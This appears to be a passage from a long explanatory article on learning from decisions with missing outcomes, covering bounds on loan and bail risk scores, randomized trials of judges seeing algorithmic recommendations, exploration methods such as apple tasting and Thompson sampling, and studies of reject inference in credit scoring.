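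The choice of Γ also affected how good a score appeared. With Γ at 1, a score trained on borrowers had an AUC of 0.637. With Γ at 1.5, its AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 (not much better than guessing) to 0.705.

The researchers then asked whether the score was less accurate for poorer applicants. With Γ at 1, its mean squared error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The ranges for the two groups did not meet until Γ reached 1.69. This is the breakdown level, the weakest departure from missing at random at which the conclusion could fail. Dismissing the disparity therefore requires arguing that applicants without loans are at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. That isn't far-fetched, since the multipliers in the invented example are 2.3 and 3. Reaching the breakdown level makes a disparity of zero possible, but at 1.69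 it would require the missing outcomes to be as bad as allowed for the richer group and as favourable as allowed for the poorer one.

When the researchers measured accuracy by AUC instead, it hardly differed between the groups to begin with, at 0.603 for the richer group and 0.616 for the poorer one.

These results warrant caution for two reasons. First, the errors are surprisingly large for loans that so rarely default. Predicting a 2 percent risk for everyone would give a mean squared error of about 0.02, so either the score greatly overstates many people's risk or the test data contain far more defaults than the bank's loan book. Second, a lower limit of 1 assumes that people without loans are never safer than similar borrowers, but some of them turned the bank down for a better offer.

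### A trial that measures a change exactly

Data that give only a range for each of two ways of deciding can sometimes still determine the exact difference between them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove this for a trial that randomises whether a judge sees an algorithm's recommendation. The judge still makes every decision, so a court can run such a trial even where the law forbids automated decisions.

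A judge can err by releasing someone who goes on to offend or by setting cash bail for someone who would not have offended. The court sees only the first kind of mistake. Suppose each arm of a trial has 100 cases and the arms do not differ by chance.

| | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 15 | 13 |
| Released and did not offend | 60 | 59 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 28 |

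Nobody knows how many of the 25 or the 28 would have stayed out of trouble. But random assignment means that both arms contain the same number of harmless people. The judge released 60 of them without the recommendation and 59 with it, so the recommendation must have led to exactly one more harmless person getting cash bail. It also prevented two offences. If the two kinds of mistake count equally, the recommendation reduced mistakes by one per 100 cases.

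If an unnecessary cash bail counts ℓ times as much as a release followed by an offence, then

change in loss = change in (released and offended) − ℓ × change in (released and did not offend)

D’Amour points out that this is a combination of two familiar measures:

change in loss = (1 + ℓ) × change in failure rate − ℓ × change in acceptance rate

A court that already tracks both rates in a trial therefore needs no new data. It only has to choose ℓ, which means stating how harmful it considers jailing someone needlessly.

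The proof requires that the recommendation affect defendants only through the judge's decision. This requirement would fail if the judge told a defendant about the recommendation and the defendant behaved differently. The proof also requires that the recommendation in one case not affect decisions in other cases. If a judge gradually starts to weigh all cases as the algorithm does, the two arms will become more alike and the trial will understate the effect of the recommendations.

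### The trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues ran their trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40 percent of those enrolled, and describe the results as an illustration of the method rather than the trial's final findings.

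Seeing the recommendation made the judge slightly more likely to agree with it. The judge disagreed with it in 30 percent of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 24 percent when the judge had. But the judge's decisions didn't measurably improve. The changes in both kinds of mistake were statistically insignificant, and the researchers describe the estimates as relatively precise.

The type of bail does not always match whether a person was released. Some people paid cash bail and went free, while others with signature bonds stayed in jail because another authority wanted to hold them. The method also judges every decision by how a person would behave on a signature bond, and leaves out any effect cash bail itself might have on behaviour.

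### A model acting alone

The trial had no arm in which the algorithm decided alone. The researchers could still calculate what it would have decided in every case, but the records lack outcomes for people the judge rejected but the algorithm would have approved.

With one group of cases, the range for the difference in loss between the model and the judge has a width of

(1 + ℓ) × P(model approves, judge rejects)

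The 1 + ℓ is the difference between the two possible results in each such case. If the defendant would have offended, the model makes a mistake with a loss of 1 and the judge makes none. If not, the judge makes a mistake with a loss of ℓ and the model makes none. The evaluation can therefore be precise for a model that rarely releases people whom the judge detains, but not for one that would release many more people.

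*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the earlier version of the paper, reports that in the 943 cases without a recommendation, the algorithm would have set cash bail for 195 people whom the judge released, and released 89 for whom the judge set cash bail. Those 89 are 9.4 percent of the cases, so with ℓ at 1 the range would be about 19 points wide if the researchers used only these cases.

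The data can still support a firm conclusion about harshness. If more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble, the algorithm would have set more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, no matter how the 89 would have behaved. The researchers did find significantly more unnecessary cash bail under the algorithm. The differences in releases followed by an offence were generally not significant.

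Whether the evidence favours the judge over the algorithm depends on ℓ. For new crimes, it favours the judge if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a crime. In the 2024 version, the threshold is 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. Below these thresholds the results are ambiguous, and they don't favour the algorithm at any value from 0.01 to 100. For someone who thinks a crime is worse than an unnecessary cash bail, the new-crime results are therefore ambiguous, but the violent-crime results favour the judge unless that person thinks a violent crime is more than about 2.9 times as bad.

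The researchers also tested Llama 3, an open-weight language model that is now outdated, by giving it the algorithm's inputs and asking for a decision. Like the algorithm, it would have set more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. This test didn't require a new trial, because the researchers can use the same records to bound the results of any rule whose decisions they can calculate.

### Why two arms are better than one

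Contraction tests a model on the cases of the most lenient decision-maker only. A trial with two arms can do better by taking one piece of information from each. Suppose a model would approve 70 of every 100 applicants, and that two sets of loan officers, each following a different rubric, decide on 100 randomly assigned applicants. Among the 70 whom the model would approve, the records show:

| | Strict officers | Lenient officers |
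|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 50 | 48 |
| Approved and defaulted | 5 | 12 |
| Rejected | 15 | 10 |

The lenient officers' records alone show that at least 12 of the 70 would default and at least 48 would repay, which leaves 10 uncertain. The strict officers' records show that at least 50 would repay. Random assignment gives both sets of officers the same mix of applicants, so we can combine this higher minimum with the minimum of 12 defaults, which leaves only 8 uncertain. The model's failure rate is therefore between 12 and 20 percent, compared with 12 to 22 percent using the lenient officers' records alone.

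The analyst can't add up all the approvals from both arms, because many of the applicants who repaid under one rubric would also have got a loan under the other. D'Amour notes that nobody can tell how large this overlap is, since each applicant is assessed under only one rubric.

The second arm helps here because the strict officers were better at spotting people who would repay. If the lenient officers had approved everyone the strict ones would, and others too, they would have recorded at least as many repayments and at least as many defaults, and the strict arm would have added nothing. Violations of monotonicity therefore make this range narrower, though they cause problems in other comparisons of decision-makers.

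### A rule that is better whatever the missing outcomes are

Regulators often want to know whether an institution could replace its current rule with a fairer one that is just as accurate. American employment law, for example, prohibits a selection practice with a disparate impact if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests. Liu and colleagues study this question for two groups, measuring accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group and fairness by the gap between the groups' approval rates. A rule is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other rule improves one of these three measures without worsening another.

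When outcomes are missing, nobody knows any rule's exact error rates. The researchers can still compare an alternative with the current rule by assuming the current rule was right about every missing outcome. This assumption favours the current rule as much as possible, so if the alternative still performs better, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes were. Any outcome that differs from the current rule's prediction either helps the alternative or affects both rules equally.

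Suppose the current rule would approve 100 applicants of a certain kind from each of two equally large groups. Past loan officers approved only some of them. In the first group, 60 defaulted, 10 repaid and 30 have no recorded outcome. In the second, 55 defaulted, 10 repaid and 35 have no recorded outcome. An alternative rule rejects all of these applicants and otherwise agrees with the current one. Even if everyone with a missing outcome would have repaid, the current rule makes 60 mistakes in the first group and the alternative makes 40. In the second group, the current rule makes 55 and the alternative makes 45. The alternative is therefore more accurate for both groups, and it doesn't change the gap between their approval rates.

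Liu and colleagues prove that when the current rule fails this kind of test, a single alternative would reduce errors in both groups without widening the approval gap, whatever the missing outcomes were. Their method finds the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement for both groups, and that rule doesn't use group membership as an input. When the current rule passes, it would be on the frontier under some pattern of missing outcomes, so the records can't prove that it is inferior.

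The test is hard to fail because its guarantee holds only if, in each group, more than half of the people whose decisions change have recorded outcomes showing that the current rule is wrong about them. The theorem also requires both good and bad recorded outcomes for every kind of person. A lender that has never approved anyone below a cutoff can't meet that condition, and the people below the cutoff are often the ones for whom a regulator would want a fairer rule. The October 2026 draft does not yet include an application to real data, so it is unclear how often an institution's records would meet both conditions.

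### Deciding with a wide range

A lender still has to approve or reject each applicant, and a default rate anywhere from 6.5 to 42.5 percent could leave the lender healthy or bankrupt. Whether the width of the range matters depends on the decision. If a default loses four times as much as a repaid loan earns, lending breaks even at a default rate of 20 percent. For applicants with strong records, the range is 7.5 to 17.5 percent without any assumptions, so lending to all of them would be profitable.

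A narrower range may fail to settle a different question. The officer's 640 loans earned 575 units from repayments and lost 260 on defaults, for a profit of 315. If the lender replaced the officer with a rule that approves everyone with a strong record, and rejected applicants default at one to three times the approved rate, the profit would be between 300 and 350. That range includes 315, so it doesn't show whether the rule would earn more than the officer. The lender can still work out that the rule would earn less if rejected applicants with strong records defaulted at more than 2.4 times the rate of approved ones, and a manager may have a view on whether they would.

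When the range includes the break-even risk of 20 percent, the lender needs a rule for choosing. Rambachan and colleagues analyse one that compares the worst case of approving with the worst case of rejecting. A lender that cares only about profit on its loans gets zero from rejecting, so it approves only if the top of the range is below 20 percent. A lender that also counts a good customer turned away as a loss and a default avoided as a gain, with the same weights as on its loans, approves if the midpoint of the range is below 20 percent. An applicant whose risk is between 10 and 28 percent gets a loan from the second lender but not from the first. Both lenders have the same data, so the decision depends on which gains and losses they count, and a single estimate would have hidden this.

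Ben-Michael and colleagues take the judge's decision as the default and let the algorithm override it only where the algorithm would do better even in the worst case. In Dane County, this happened only for defendants with a violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two risks. The overrides lowered the worst-case error rate by 0.4 percentage points. This rule protects people from an unproven algorithm, but it also favors the existing system, which never had to pass the same test.

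A lender that approves people only when the worst case is acceptable will keep rejecting the people it knows least about, so it will not learn their outcomes. Without further assumptions, it can narrow its range only by recording more outcomes. The range shrinks by one percentage point for every 10 of the 360 rejected applicants that the lender approves instead.

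## The case for approving some people in order to learn

Inferring missing outcomes, comparing decision-makers and reporting a range all rely on outcomes from past approvals, so none of them can supply outcomes for a kind of applicant that every decision-maker rejected. The fourth view is that the lender should approve some of these applicants to see whether they repay, which researchers call exploration.

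### A lender that gives up after one default

Suppose a lender starts serving a group of people it knows nothing about. It treats every repayment rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely (a uniform prior). It gains one unit when a borrower repays and loses one when a borrower defaults, so lending to the group is profitable if more than half of its members would repay. The lender makes one loan, and the borrower defaults.

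With a uniform prior, Bayes' rule gives

expected repayment rate = (1 + repayments) / (2 + loans)

which is now one third. Another loan would lose a third of a unit on average, so a lender that considers only the next loan stops lending to the group. It then gets no more outcomes, and its estimate stays at one third for good.

One default is weak evidence, though. The probability density of the repayment rate p is now 2(1 − p), so there is a 25 percent chance that p is above one half and the group is profitable. This lender will never find out whether it is.

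A few repayments at the start don't remove the risk that a lender will abandon a profitable group. If it lends for as long as its estimate of the repayment rate is at least 50 percent, it still has a one in four chance of abandoning a group in which 80 percent would repay, and a two in three chance of abandoning one in which 60 percent would. The opposite mistake doesn't last, because a lender that keeps lending to an unprofitable group sees the defaults and eventually stops.

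Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) study this asymmetry with the same gains and losses in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*. They describe a model's wrong approvals as self-correcting and its wrong rejections as self-fulfilling, because the outcomes that would correct the rejections never enter the training data.

Suppose the lender expects another 1,000 applicants from the group after that first default. It lends to the next 20 regardless, then lends to the other 980 only if its estimate has risen above one half. About three times in four, it stops after the 20 test loans, with an average loss of 11 units. About one time in four, it continues and makes an average profit of 306 units. Across both cases, the plan earns an average of 64 units, while giving up after the first default earns nothing. The test is profitable on average because the lender can use the result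 for 980 later decisions. With only 50 more applicants, a test of 20 loans would lose money on average.

### Why a cutoff can stay wrong

Most lenders know more about applicants than which group they belong to. They rank applicants by a score and approve everyone above a cutoff. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulates a new bank that does this with American credit scores. The bank breaks even if 70 percent of its borrowers repay, but it doesn't know how repayment depends on the score. It starts with a guessed cutoff, records who repays, fits a logistic regression and uses the model for later decisions.

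When the first cutoff was 650 or higher, the resulting rule was practically useless, and more data of the same kind did not help. A more lenient first cutoff could lead to a nearly optimal rule, but a new bank doesn't know in advance which cutoffs are lenient enough.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that repeated updating can fail. If the first rule is too strict and no update ever approves anyone the previous rule would have rejected, the lender never reaches the best rule, however many times it updates. This result is nearly obvious, but their account of which learning methods behave this way is useful. Some methods change a model only when it makes errors on its training data. If a lender is so cautious that all its borrowers repay, the model makes no errors and the rule stays the same. Logistic regression may avoid this problem because it can extend a pattern below the cutoff and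 approve new people, but only if the pattern continues there.

Their remedy is an exploring policy, which deliberately creates overlap by giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval. They prove that, with unlimited data, the outcomes collected under any exploring policy are enough to find rules arbitrarily close to the best one. In the worst-case example from Valdrighi and colleagues, randomly approving even a handful of the rejected applicants would have exposed the model's error.

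Kilbertus and colleagues point out that a lender could explore without randomizing, by approving every nth applicant. A fixed cutoff fails because it permanently shuts out some kinds of applicant, and a lender can avoid that with either a lottery or a schedule.

### Apple tasting

Computer scientists have a theory of how many mistakes this sort of learning requires. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced a game in which a learner gets feedback only on the cases it accepts. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the learner sees T apples one at a time and either tastes each one or throws it away. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is throwing away a good one. The learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it, just as a lender finds out about repayment only by lending.

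Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, trace the name "apple tasting" to a packing plant where the taster looks for bad apples to keep off the market. Biting into a good apple wastes it, so the losses are reversed, but the feedback is the same. Their practical example is fraud detection, where a card company can find out right away whether a payment is fraudulent only if it investigates.

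The theory measures a learner by its regret:

regret = expected mistakes of the learner − mistakes of the best single rule

The best single rule is the one in a fixed class, such as all cutoffs on a credit score, that would have made the fewest mistakes in hindsight. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner's disadvantage per case does not shrink. If regret grows in proportion to √T, it might be 100 after 10,000 cases and 1,000 after a million, so the disadvantage per case falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

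The square root comes from a short calculation. Take a learner that would wrongly reject at most M cases if it always saw the right answer afterwards. In apple tasting, it sees the right answer only for cases it approves, so it approves a random share ε of the cases it would otherwise reject. This adds at most εT wrong approvals. The learner now repeats a wrong rejection about 1/ε times before it happens to approve such a case and correct itself, which adds about M/ε mistakes. The total, εT + M/ε, is smallest when ε = √(M/T), where it equals 2√(TM). With 10,000 cases and M equal to 4, the learner should approve 2 percent of the cases it would otherwise reject, and exploration and repeated wrong rejections each add up to about 200 mistakes.

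This matches a bound that Helmbold and colleagues proved in 2000, in a later version of their work. They assumed that one rule in the class is always right and showed that a randomised learner makes at most M₊ + 2√(TM₋) mistakes on average. M₊ and M₋ are the maximum numbers of wrong approvals and wrong rejections that the underlying learner would make with full feedback. Each wrong approval counts only once in the bound because the learner sees the mistake.

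The number of mistakes also depends on what the lender has to learn. Raman and colleagues prove that, when one rule is always right, the unavoidable number of mistakes either stays constant, grows like √T or grows like T. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of applicant and exactly one kind defaults. A lender that approves everybody until it meets that kind makes only one mistake. If exactly one kind repays, approving everybody could lead to defaults on nearly every loan, and the unavoidable number of mistakes grows like √T. A lender that learned every applicant's outcome would need to make only one mistake in either case.

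Raman and colleagues also settled what happens when no rule is always right, a question Helmbold and colleagues had left open. Regret is then at most 3√(LT log T), and for any learner it can reach at least √(LT/8). T is the number of cases, and L is the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner when the learner sees every outcome and one rule is always right. With L equal to 1 and 10,000 cases, the two limits are about 910 and 35. The theory therefore shows how regret grows, but the limits are too far apart to help a lender much with budgeting.

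Until recently, nearly all known methods for apple tasting relied on chance. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gave the first widely applicable deterministic method, and proved that when one rule is always right, a deterministic learner can learn any class of rules that a randomised one can. The deterministic learner makes at most a constant times √(LT log T) mistakes, a bound about √(log T) times larger than with randomness. This is consistent with what Kilbertus and colleagues found about cutoffs, because a deterministic learner can succeed if it sometimes approves a case that looks bad, which a fixed cutoff never does.

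In all of this work, an opponent chooses which apple comes next. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose instead, like an employer who decides whom to interview first and uses what they learn to pick the next person. When one rule is always right, there are now four possibilities for the number of mistakes in n cases: it stays constant, grows without limit but no faster than log n, grows roughly like √n, or grows like n. Choosing the order doesn't always help. If exactly one of infinitely many kinds of applicant is good, the number of mistakes still grows roughly like √n. When no rule is always right, only the last two rates are possible.

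These results are for a setting where a default and a wrongly refused loan count as equally bad, and where the learner sees each outcome before making the next decision. A lender may wait months or years for an outcome and can make thousands of loans in the meantime.

### Giving uncertain applicants the benefit of the doubt

A lender that approves a random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject is as likely to lend to people it knows are bad risks as to people it knows little about. Several methods direct exploration towards the second group.

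Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out the best possible policy for a single group, such as the one in the example. The lender keeps two counts. One is the number of loans plus 2, called n, and the other is the number of repayments plus 1, called s, so that its expected repayment rate is s/n. Profit one applicant later is worth γ times as much as profit now, where γ is a little below 1. If c is the repayment rate at which lending breaks even, the value of being in state (n, s) is

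V(n, s) = max{ s/n − c + γ[ (s/n) V(n+1, s+1) + (1 − s/n) V(n+1, s) ], 0 }

The first part, s/n − c, is the expected profit on the next loan. The part in square brackets is the value of the lender's position after it learns whether the borrower repaid. The lender makes the loan if their sum is above zero, even if the first part is negative. To solve the equation, the lender assumes that it will know the true rate after some large number of loans, then works backwards. This takes less than a second on a laptop for 1,000 loans.

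The solution is a cutoff on the expected repayment rate that starts below c and rises towards c as outcomes accumulate. In the example, with γ at 0.99, the lender keeps lending after two defaults in a row but stops after a third, when the chance that the group is profitable is about 6 percent. Even the best policy sometimes abandons a profitable group for ever, because further testing would cost more than the information is worth.

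That conclusion depends on discounting. If the lender cares only about its average profit over an endless future, Wei proves that it should always keep some chance of approval, whatever it has seen, because any finite cost of learning disappears in the average. Wei also notes a kind of unfairness in the moving cutoff, since early applicants face a more lenient rule than identical people who apply later.

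*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the policy to applicants with recorded features. If the features take only a few values, the lender runs a separate copy of the policy for each kind of applicant. A rare kind justifies less exploration because the lender waits longer for the next applicant of that kind. If a kind makes up a tenth of all applicants, a γ of 0.99 becomes about 0.91. With many features, the lender needs a model to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying. It retrains the model on resampled data and uses the variation in the estimates to measure how much it knows. In experiments on lending and criminal justice data, the version for a few kinds of applicant consistently earned more than competing policies without any tuning.

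Pacchiano and colleagues have a simpler method, which also works with neural networks. When someone applies, the lender does the following:

1. Add the applicant to the training data with an invented label: repaid.
2. Retrain the model.
3. Approve the applicant if the retrained model predicts repayment.
4. Remove the invented label and, if the lender made the loan, record the real outcome when it arrives.

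One invented repayment hardly changes the prediction when the data already contain many similar borrowers who defaulted, so the lender rejects the applicant. It can lead the lender to approve when the data contain few similar borrowers. On three benchmark problems, the method matched or beat random exploration and a leading method for neural networks. Among applicants whom the ordinary model would have rejected, it was three to five times as likely to approve those who would repay as those who would not, a distinction random exploration can't make.

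In Thompson sampling, the lender draws one repayment rate at random from its current beliefs and lends if that rate is profitable. After one default, the chance of drawing a rate above one half is 25 percent, so the lender approves the next applicant with that probability. Grant and Leslie prove that, for a logistic model with d features, the method's average regret grows no faster than √(dT log T). In their simulations, it outperformed existing methods. They also note that methods that add a fixed bonus for uncertainty can be too cautious in practice.

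The table applies each method to the example group when every loan to that group so far has defaulted. The column for an invented repayment adds one repayment to the lender's counts instead of retraining a neural network.

| Defaults in a row | Expected repayment rate | Next loan only | Invented repayment | Wei's policy, γ = 0.99 | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | Stop | Lend (just breaks even) | Lend | Lend with 25% chance |
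| 2 | 25% | Stopped | Stop | Lend | Lend with 12.5% chance |
| 3 | 20% | Stopped | Stopped | Stop | Lend with 6% chance |

### A random sample of the rejected applicants

These methods aim to make good decisions. A lender may only want to learn how its rejected applicants would have behaved. The simplest and best understood design for this is to let the loan officer decide as usual, then give loans to a random sample of the rejected applicants. The consumer lender Monedo has approved applicants at random.

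If the lender with 1,000 applicants approves a random 10 percent of the 360 its officer rejected, it makes 36 extra loans. Since 155 of the 360 would have defaulted, it should expect about 15.5 defaults among the 36.

Each of these borrowers had a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn, so each one represents ten rejected applicants. The general rule is to weight every recorded outcome by

1 / P(approved)

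The 640 people the officer approved were certain to get a loan, so their outcomes have a weight of 1, and outcomes from the lottery have a weight of 10. The estimated default rate is

(65 + 10 × defaults in the sample) / 1,000

The estimate is 21.5 percent if 15 of the 36 default and 22.5 percent if 16 do. The average estimate over all possible draws is exactly 22 percent, the true rate, so the estimate is unbiased.

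The estimate from a single lottery has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so it will usually fall between 16 and 28 percent. That range is about as wide as the 13 to 26 percent that the lender got by assuming that rejected applicants default at one to three times the rate of approved applicants with the same credit record. But the lottery doesn't require the lender to assume anything about how risky the rejected applicants are. It is also precise enough to cast serious doubt on the extrapolated estimate of 13 percent, which is three standard errors below the true rate.

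The sample is useful because the lender chose it by lottery, which makes the 36 people typical of the 360, apart from chance differences, even in traits that nobody recorded. If the officer had picked the 36 most promising people instead, the lender could learn little about the other 324 from their repayments. Without random selection, the 36 extra outcomes would narrow the assumption-free range only from 36 points to 32.4.

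Reweighting in reject inference uses the same formula, but the lender has to estimate each applicant's chance of approval from the recorded features. With a lottery, the lender sets that chance. An officer's impressions still determine who enters the lottery, but they can't affect which entrants get approved.

The lender can use the same weights to train a model or to test one. For example, it could estimate the profit from approving everyone with a weak credit record, even though the officer rejected most of them. Kilbertus and colleagues use this weighting to compare a new policy with an old one. They warn that it becomes unreliable when the old policy rarely approved the people the new one would approve. If the lender drew only 1 percent of its rejected applicants, it would make 3 or 4 extra loans, each with a weight of 100, and the standard error would be about 9 points.

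Thompson sampling allows such weights because the lender can calculate and record each applicant's chance of approval. Wei's policy and the invented repayments don't, because they give each applicant a definite yes or no. The lender still gets useful outcomes, but it can't treat them as a random sample of any group of applicants. A lender that wants both good decisions and a trustworthy estimate of the overall default rate might use one of these methods for most applicants and hold a small lottery among the rest.

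### Lending near the cutoff

A lottery among all rejected applicants includes people who are almost certain to default. Lenders can lose less money by limiting it to applicants who only just missed approval. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* describes a lender on the outskirts of Manila that made three-month loans to people with very small businesses. Researchers helped it build a model that sorted applicants into creditworthy, uncreditworthy and marginal, and the marginal ones got a loan with a probability set in advance. The study covered 1,601 people, and the loans averaged 225 dollars. It was meant to measure how loans affect borrowers, but the same design gives a lender repayment records for marginal applicants it might otherwise have refused.

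In another trial, described in the AEA RCT Registry, a lender rejected about half of 3,000 new applicants. A computer then picked some of the rejected applicants at random, leaving out those who were clearly uncreditworthy, and loan officers were encouraged to reconsider the people picked. The officers made the final decision. This is probably easier for a lender to accept, but the lender can't use the simple weights if officers turn down some of those people based on their own impressions, because it then knows each applicant's chance of being reconsidered but not their chance of getting a loan.

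Kilbertus and colleagues propose a gradual version. The lender approves everyone whose score is above the cutoff, which means everyone predicted to be profitable, and approves the rest with a probability that falls with the score but never reaches zero. If the cutoff is zero and the probability follows a logistic curve, an applicant just below the cutoff has about a 50 percent chance of approval, one at −2 has a 12 percent chance, and one at −4 has a 2 percent chance.

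They tested this on records of people screened with a risk tool in Broward County, Florida, treating the records as the whole population and hiding the outcomes of anyone their policy would have detained. The exploring policies did slightly worse than a fixed cutoff at first, but halfway through the 200 rounds their total results had caught up, even counting the losses from exploring. These policies also left a smaller gap in release rates between white people and others. The researchers acknowledge that the records probably have selective labels of their own, so the test shows how quickly exploration can make up for its early losses in a realistic setting, but not what would happen in Broward County.

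Very low scorers still have a small chance of approval under that policy. In *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) add a floor, a score below which the lender approves no one. As its estimates improve, the lender adjusts the floor and how often it approves applicants between the floor and the cutoff. In their experiments this cost less than exploring without a floor. They prove that the lender's estimates still converge on the truth if the scores in each group have a single-peaked distribution. The lender has no outcomes from below the floor, so it relies on the assumed shape of the distribution there, much like an analyst who fits bell curves to applicants' scores. It relies on that shape less when the floor is lower.

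Yang and colleagues also suggest offering something smaller than full approval. A lender could make a small loan or issue a card with a low limit, and an employer could offer an internship. A default on a small loan costs less, but the lender also learns less from repayment because it measures something slightly different. Someone who repays 200 dollars on time may still default on 5,000. In their model, full loans correct the lender's estimates faster, but small loans can be cheaper overall.

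## Does inferring the missing outcomes improve lending?

Loans to people a lender would normally refuse are also the only direct test of reject inference, because checking an inferred outcome requires somebody to lend to that applicant and see whether they repay. Few lenders have made many such loans, which is one reason the argument about reject inference has lasted more than thirty years. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some people in the field think any benefit is pure chance, while others consider it good practice that can bring moderate gains.

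Most studies have tested reject inference on approved customers. These tests can't show whether it improves lending, because two scorecards that disagree only about rejected applicants will get identical results. Kozodoi and colleagues, who used a sample of randomly approved loans, call such tests misleading and found that only Banasik, Crook and their co-authors had previously used comparable data.

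### A lender that accepted nearly everyone

The credit supplier that Banasik and Crook describe made the first good test possible by occasionally accepting almost everybody. In *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, Crook and Banasik (2004) used its records of 12,208 people who applied for a credit product in 1997. The lender had noted whether its scorecard would normally have accepted each person, so the researchers could hide the outcomes of those it would have rejected, train a model on the others and test it on everyone. They counted an account as bad if the lender sent it to debt recovery within 12 months.

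The lender's normal rule would have accepted 67 percent of these applicants. A logistic regression trained on that group had an AUC of 0.782 among all applicants, and one trained on everybody had an AUC of 0.784. Even knowing every missing outcome would have added only 0.002, so reject inference could gain almost nothing. Reweighting lowered the AUC by about 0.005. Banasik, Crook and Thomas had already found, using the same data in *Sample Selection Bias in Credit Scoring Models* (2003), that a bivariate probit brought minimal improvement.

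A stricter lender has more missing outcomes, so it might gain more from inferring them. To test this, Crook and Banasik built a new acceptance scorecard from the 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to rank the 9,668 applicants in England and Wales. The repayment rate was 89 percent in the safest fifth and 45 percent in the riskiest. They pretended that the lender had accepted only the safest 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent. They gave the acceptance scorecard some features that the repayment model lacked, and vice versa, to imitate staff overrides and changes in the available data.

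| Share accepted | Trained on accepted | Reweighted | Trained on everyone | Trained and tested on accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.782 | 0.737 | 0.805 | 0.865 |
| 40% | 0.793 | 0.710 | 0.805 | 0.825 |
| 60% | 0.801 | 0.792 | 0.805 | 0.818 |
| 80% | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.805 | 0.811 |

The table reports AUCs, measured on every kind of applicant except in the last column. Training only on approved applicants lowered the AUC by just 0.023, even when the lender rejected four applicants in five. Reweighting did not recover that loss, and it made the model considerably worse when the lender was strict. Uneven weights are a likely reason, since the strictest rule left only 139 defaulters in the training data.

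The last column shows what a lender would have believed if it had tested its model on accepted applicants, as is usual. The strictest lender would have overestimated its AUC by 0.083, nearly four times the AUC it lost in training. Crook and Banasik call this error the "accept analysis delusion". The error was larger for the share of people the model classified correctly, which appeared to be 89 percent but was 70 percent.

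Correcting the model's cutoff would achieve much of the remaining possible improvement. The researchers set each model's cutoff so that it classified as many people as bad as there were bad accounts in its training data. Only 11 percent of the safest fifth were bad, compared with 33 percent of all applicants, so a cutoff based on the safest fifth was far too lenient for everyone else. With that cutoff, the strictest lender's model classified 70.2 percent of applicants correctly. Setting the same model's cutoff with the true overall rate raised this to 72.6 percent, and a model trained on everyone reached 73.5 percent. A strict lender would therefore gain more from learning its applicants' overall default rate than from re-estimating all the weights in its scorecard.

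Extrapolation is an attempt to estimate that rate from the lender's own files. Crook and Banasik labelled the rejected applicants with a score cutoff and retrained, but the strictest lender's model stayed at 69.8 percent. They conclude that the method is "both useless and harmless". Real outcomes from other sources may work better. Crook and Banasik cite a study of business leases in which Ash and Meester used records of how rejected applicants had repaid other suppliers. The estimated share of bad accounts came considerably closer to the actual share.

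These results come from one product in 1997 and from models with at most 46 features, so they do not show whether a lender with thousands of features and more flexible models would benefit from a better method.

### Random approvals at Monedo

Monedo, the consumer lender that approved some applicants at random, offered small loans in Spain and recorded 2,409 features for each application. Kozodoi and colleagues had data on 39,579 applicants Monedo had approved in the ordinary way, 18,047 it had rejected and 1,967 it had approved at random. They counted borrowers as having defaulted if they were delinquent for at least three months in a row. By this definition, 39 percent of the ordinary borrowers defaulted, compared with 66 percent of those approved at random.

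The file probably leaves out many applicants Monedo rejected. It contains twice as many approved applicants as rejected ones, although Monedo historically accepted only 20 to 40 percent. Even if all 18,047 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the default rate for the ordinary applications in the file would be 58 percent, below the 66 percent in the random sample. The missing rejections don't invalidate the random sample as a test, but a lender with complete files might get different results from methods that use rejected applicants' features.

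The researchers' training method, bias-aware self-learning, labels only a small selection of rejected applicants:

1. Measure how closely each rejected applicant resembles the approved ones. Drop the least similar, whose outcomes are too hard to predict, and the most similar, who add little information.
2. Take a random sample of those who remain and estimate their risk with a logistic regression trained on the labelled data.
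3. Label the safest as repayers and a larger number of the riskiest as defaulters. Leave everyone in between unlabelled.
4. Add the newly labelled people to the training data and train the actual scorecard, which is an ensemble of decision trees.
5. Estimate how well the scorecard would perform on all applicants. Repeat from step 2 until it stops improving.

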